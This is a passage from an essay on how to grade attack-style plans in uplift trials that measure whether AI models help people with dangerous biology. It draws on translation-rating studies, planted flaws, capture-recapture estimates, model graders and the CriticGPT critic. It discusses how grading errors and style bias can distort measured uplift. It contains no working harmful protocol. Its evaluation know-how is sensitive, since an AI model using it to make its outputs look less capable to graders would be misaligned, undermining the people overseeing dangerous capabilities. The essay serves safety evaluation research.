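To test their raters' attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Raters who marked errors before scoring caught the nonsense in their markings only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for professionals using a more detailed error scheme. But the first group scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, so some of them probably noticed the damage but didn't mark it. Researchers should ask graders about any low score that the marked errors don't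 explain.

#### Time and a second reading

Marking errors achieves little if the raters hurry. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) compared three sets of ratings of the same eight English-to-Russian translation sources:

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Quality levels they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard competition raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
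| In-house evaluators, nearly the same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, refined method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the competition's raters, although the instructions hardly differed. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the protocol. Nobody had planted errors, so some of the extra marks could be false alarms. But random false alarms wouldn't have helped the raters tell the translations apart.

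The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately. They found that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still writing less naturally. A separate clarity score might also help plan graders, because it gives them a place to record that a plan reads well.

A second reading turns up more errors, even when the same person does it. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise existing error marks. When translators revised their own marks, they added 30 to 41 for every hundred existing marks, depending on the language. When they revised a colleague's, they added 55 to 59 and deleted 21 to 25. Separate groups of raters agreed more closely after these revisions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but the added marks suggest that professionals miss many errors in one careful pass.

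Translators grading a translation can check it against the original text, whereas plan graders have to know or reconstruct what each step should have been. The translation results are therefore good evidence that the grading method matters, but a poor guide to how many errors plan graders would find.

### Putting seeded plans into the batch

Researchers can measure the miss rate by mixing in plans that each contain one planted fatal flaw, without telling the graders which plans these are. A catch should count only if the grader names the planted flaw, because a grader may fail the plan for another reason. Researchers also need plans with planted flaws from both arms, since bias in measured uplift depends on how much the two miss rates differ.

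With 50 seeded plans from each arm and miss rates near 40%, each estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A trial of that size could reveal a very large gap between the arms but not a modest one. Developers could pool results across trials if they kept the same graders and instructions.

How well a test measures graders depends on the errors planted in it, since random words are much easier to spot than a wrong dose. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to plant subtle bugs in computer code for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors edited a bug into an answer from ChatGPT, explained it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that a language model missed it in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than the ones reviewers had already spotted in ChatGPT's ordinary output, so planting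 errors this way could make graders look worse than they are.

As a reasonable compromise, researchers could collect the fatal flaws that experts found in earlier trials and insert each one into new plans from both arms. The collection would still leave out errors that no expert had noticed.

Measuring the recognition rate is harder because it requires plans that work, and nobody should create a working attack plan to test graders. Researchers would have to use harmless protocols that a laboratory has already carried out, and assume that graders judge attack plans the same way. Even an attack plan with a planted flaw needs careful handling, since someone who learned what the flaw was could repair it.

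### Estimating unseen errors from two graders

Researchers can also estimate how many natural errors remain by comparing two graders who work separately. Suppose Ana finds 6 errors in a plan, Ben finds 5, and they share 3. Ben found half of Ana's errors, so he seems to catch about half of all errors. If his 5 are half of the total, the plan has 10. Together they found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, which leaves 2 that neither saw. In general, if the graders find n₁ and n₂ errors and share s of them, the estimated total is

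N = n₁ × n₂ / s

Biologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) examined the use of the formula in software inspections, which find only 57% of defects on average.

Small counts make the estimate jumpy. If Ana and Ben had shared 2 errors, it would be 15, and if they had shared 4, it would be 7.5. In simulated inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger got the best decisions about whether to inspect again from a version by Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples:

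N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (s + 1) − 1

For Ana and Ben, this gives 9.5. Pooling the counts from all the plans in an arm would steady the estimate further.

#### Why hard errors make the estimate too low

The simple formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a plan has 10 easy errors, each of which a grader catches 80% of the time, and 10 hard ones, each of which a grader catches 10% of the time. On average, the graders find:

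| | Errors present | Each grader finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hard errors | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All errors | 20 | 9 | 6.5 |

The formula gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5 errors. The graders have found 11.5 between them, so they seem to have missed only one, but they actually missed 8 or 9. They look thorough because they agree on the easy errors. Fluent text could easily produce this pattern.

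Real inspections show the same problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000) found that estimates from software requirements inspections tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a model that allows some errors to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimation, and improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience.

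Graders with different specialities can push the estimate the other way. If one checks only quantities and the other only transport, they will find few errors in common, even if each is thorough, and the formula will give a high estimate of how many remain. The graders should therefore have the same brief. For Amazon's panels, that would mean comparing the two technical experts with each other and doing the same for the two operational experts.

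The formula doesn't work when neither grader finds any errors, because it then divides zero by zero. Only seeded plans can help show whether a plan that looks clean probably is.

### Rewriting every plan in one plain format

Before grading, researchers could also rewrite all the plans from both arms as short numbered steps with standard units. Graders would then have less style to reward and would find the quantities in the same place each time.

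Rewriting a plan can change its substance. A model that tidies up the tomato plan might change 500 ml to 50 ml because the label implies that amount, fixing the fatal flaw before any grader sees it. It might also introduce a mistake, fill a gap that would have stopped the beginner, or remove a useful warning by changing "perhaps 5 ml" to "5 ml".

Accidental repairs distort measured uplift in the same way as missed errors. Suppose 10% of control plans and 30% of AI-assisted plans are workable, every flawed plan has one flaw, and rewriting repairs a fifth of those flaws. The workable shares become 28% and 44%, so the measured ratio is about 1.6 instead of the true 3, even if the graders judge every rewritten plan correctly. If the rewriter repairs flaws more often in one arm, the measured ratio could be too high or too low.

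A few precautions would limit the damage:

- A program copies the numbers, product names and citations, so that the rewriter can't alter them.
- Somebody who doesn't know the arm compares the claims before and after.
- Seeded plans go through the same rewriting, which shows how many planted errors survive.

Graders could also read the original once they have scored the plain version, because rewriting hides clues such as a sudden change of units.

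Even perfect rewriting removes only the influence of style, and experts overrated the AI's research proposals although all the proposals had a matching style.

### Models as graders

Grading by language model is cheap enough to repeat many times. In RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an automated grader to score answers from 11 models, including instructions for common laboratory techniques. Early checks suggested that it scored about as well as human experts, but the team called for a more rigorous study. They also identified the sequence of steps as a problem in designing rubrics, which is worrying because a misplaced step can ruin a procedure in which every sentence is correct.

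*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a model grader on school essays, responses to harmful requests and two sets of biology problems. Putting the whole rubric into a single prompt worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline model graders. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. This shows that more structure can fail to help, but it isn't direct evidence against listing a plan's claims, because the study split up the rubric and not the text. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

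Dev and colleagues measured accuracy by how closely the model matched expert scores. This is sensible for many purposes, but it can't reveal errors the experts share. If experts overrate fluent plans, a model that matches their scores perfectly will overrate them too.

Style can also bias model graders. Dev and colleagues note that they can favour longer answers and text like their own. Language models acting as reviewers also gave higher scores to papers that researchers had rewritten to sound more confident. In an uplift study, a preference for model-written prose would inflate the AI arm's scores.

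Rubrics can also reward length, no matter who applies them. Mythos 5 lost points for skipping small steps in a virology task and fell below 0.80, the threshold above which Anthropic treats a score as notable, even though the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. A grader looking for errors would ignore a missing step unless its absence would cause a person with the stated skills to fail.

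### Models as critics

Models may be more useful for finding errors than for giving scores. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on faulty code. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

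Human reviewers working with CriticGPT did best. They started with its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, and wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone.

OpenAI then ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without the critic, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only the answers it had selected as most likely to be faulty. Still, the critic exposed serious problems that the first reviewer had missed.

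Later work in translation supports this. In Riley and colleagues' study, professional translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the models did. Even so, translators produced better ratings and took 2 to 12% less time when they started from the models' marks. The strongest evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) could mark translation errors as well as experts, at about a twentieth of the cost.

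Plans are a harder test than the short pieces of code OpenAI used. OpenAI did not study bugs that spread across many lines, and a contradiction between the first and sixth pages of a plan is that kind of error. Reviewers could also run the code to check a critic's comment, whereas a plan grader has to judge the objection by reasoning.

Participants in the AI arm may already have asked their model to check the plan, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that this model misses. If graders use the same model as their critic, it will probably miss more flaws in the AI arm than in the control arm and inflate the uplift estimate. A critic from another developer is better, though different models can miss the same errors. Testing the critic on seeded plans from both arms would show whether they do.

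### False alarms, long hours and unforeseen flaws

People who look hard for errors will report some that aren't there. Suppose a sound plan contains 40 checkable claims and a grader wrongly calls 1% of such claims fatal. The chance of no false alarms is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. With 100 claims, it is 37%. A protocol that catches more flaws could therefore reduce the share of sound plans that graders recognize as sound, enough to make uplift harder to detect.

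Requiring evidence for every fatal flaw a grader reports should help. The grader would have to give the calculation, the source or the step at which the procedure fails, and another expert would try to refute the claim. Riley and colleagues tested how well second readers reject false alarms by adding random error marks to correct text. The readers deleted 82% of these marks in one language pair and 71% in the other, but one reader left 79% unchanged. Researchers should test each grader this way before relying on them to reject false alarms from other people or models.

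Detailed plans attract more objections because they contain more to object to. If AI-assisted plans are longer, nitpicking could make them look worse than vague control plans that offer nothing to criticize. Graders can avoid this by recording how serious the errors are separately from how many there are, and letting only fatal flaws affect the verdict. They also need to count an omission as an error whenever it would stop the person in the scenario.

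These protocols take more of the graders' time. Popov and colleagues' professionals took 11 times as long per passage as the competition's raters. If two experts spend five hours each on a plan, a trial with 12 people in each of two arms needs 240 hours of grading. That seems feasible for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. A trial with 500 plans would need 5,000 hours, and would have to find ways to reduce them.

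Much of the work doesn't require a specialist. Assistants can search for sources, and a program can repeat the arithmetic once somebody has entered the figures. A plan fails once two experts confirm a fatal flaw. They can then stop grading it, but the study won't have a full count of its errors. Large trials could reserve the full protocol for plans that pass a first reading and a random sample of those that fail. The sample is needed to estimate how many workable plans the first reading rejected.

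Gates cause a different problem, because a grader who has ticked every box may stop looking for other flaws. A rubric for the tomato plan might have gates for frost, light and water but none for the strength of the feed. One remedy is to ask graders, after the last gate, what else would stop the plan from working. If a grader names a new fatal flaw, the researchers can add a gate for it and recheck every plan in both arms. Rechecking only the plan that prompted the change would hold one participant to a stricter standard than the others.

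Researchers can test this remedy by planting flaws that no gate covers and counting how many graders find them. The test can't include flaws that nobody in the field has discovered yet, because someone has to know about a flaw to plant it.
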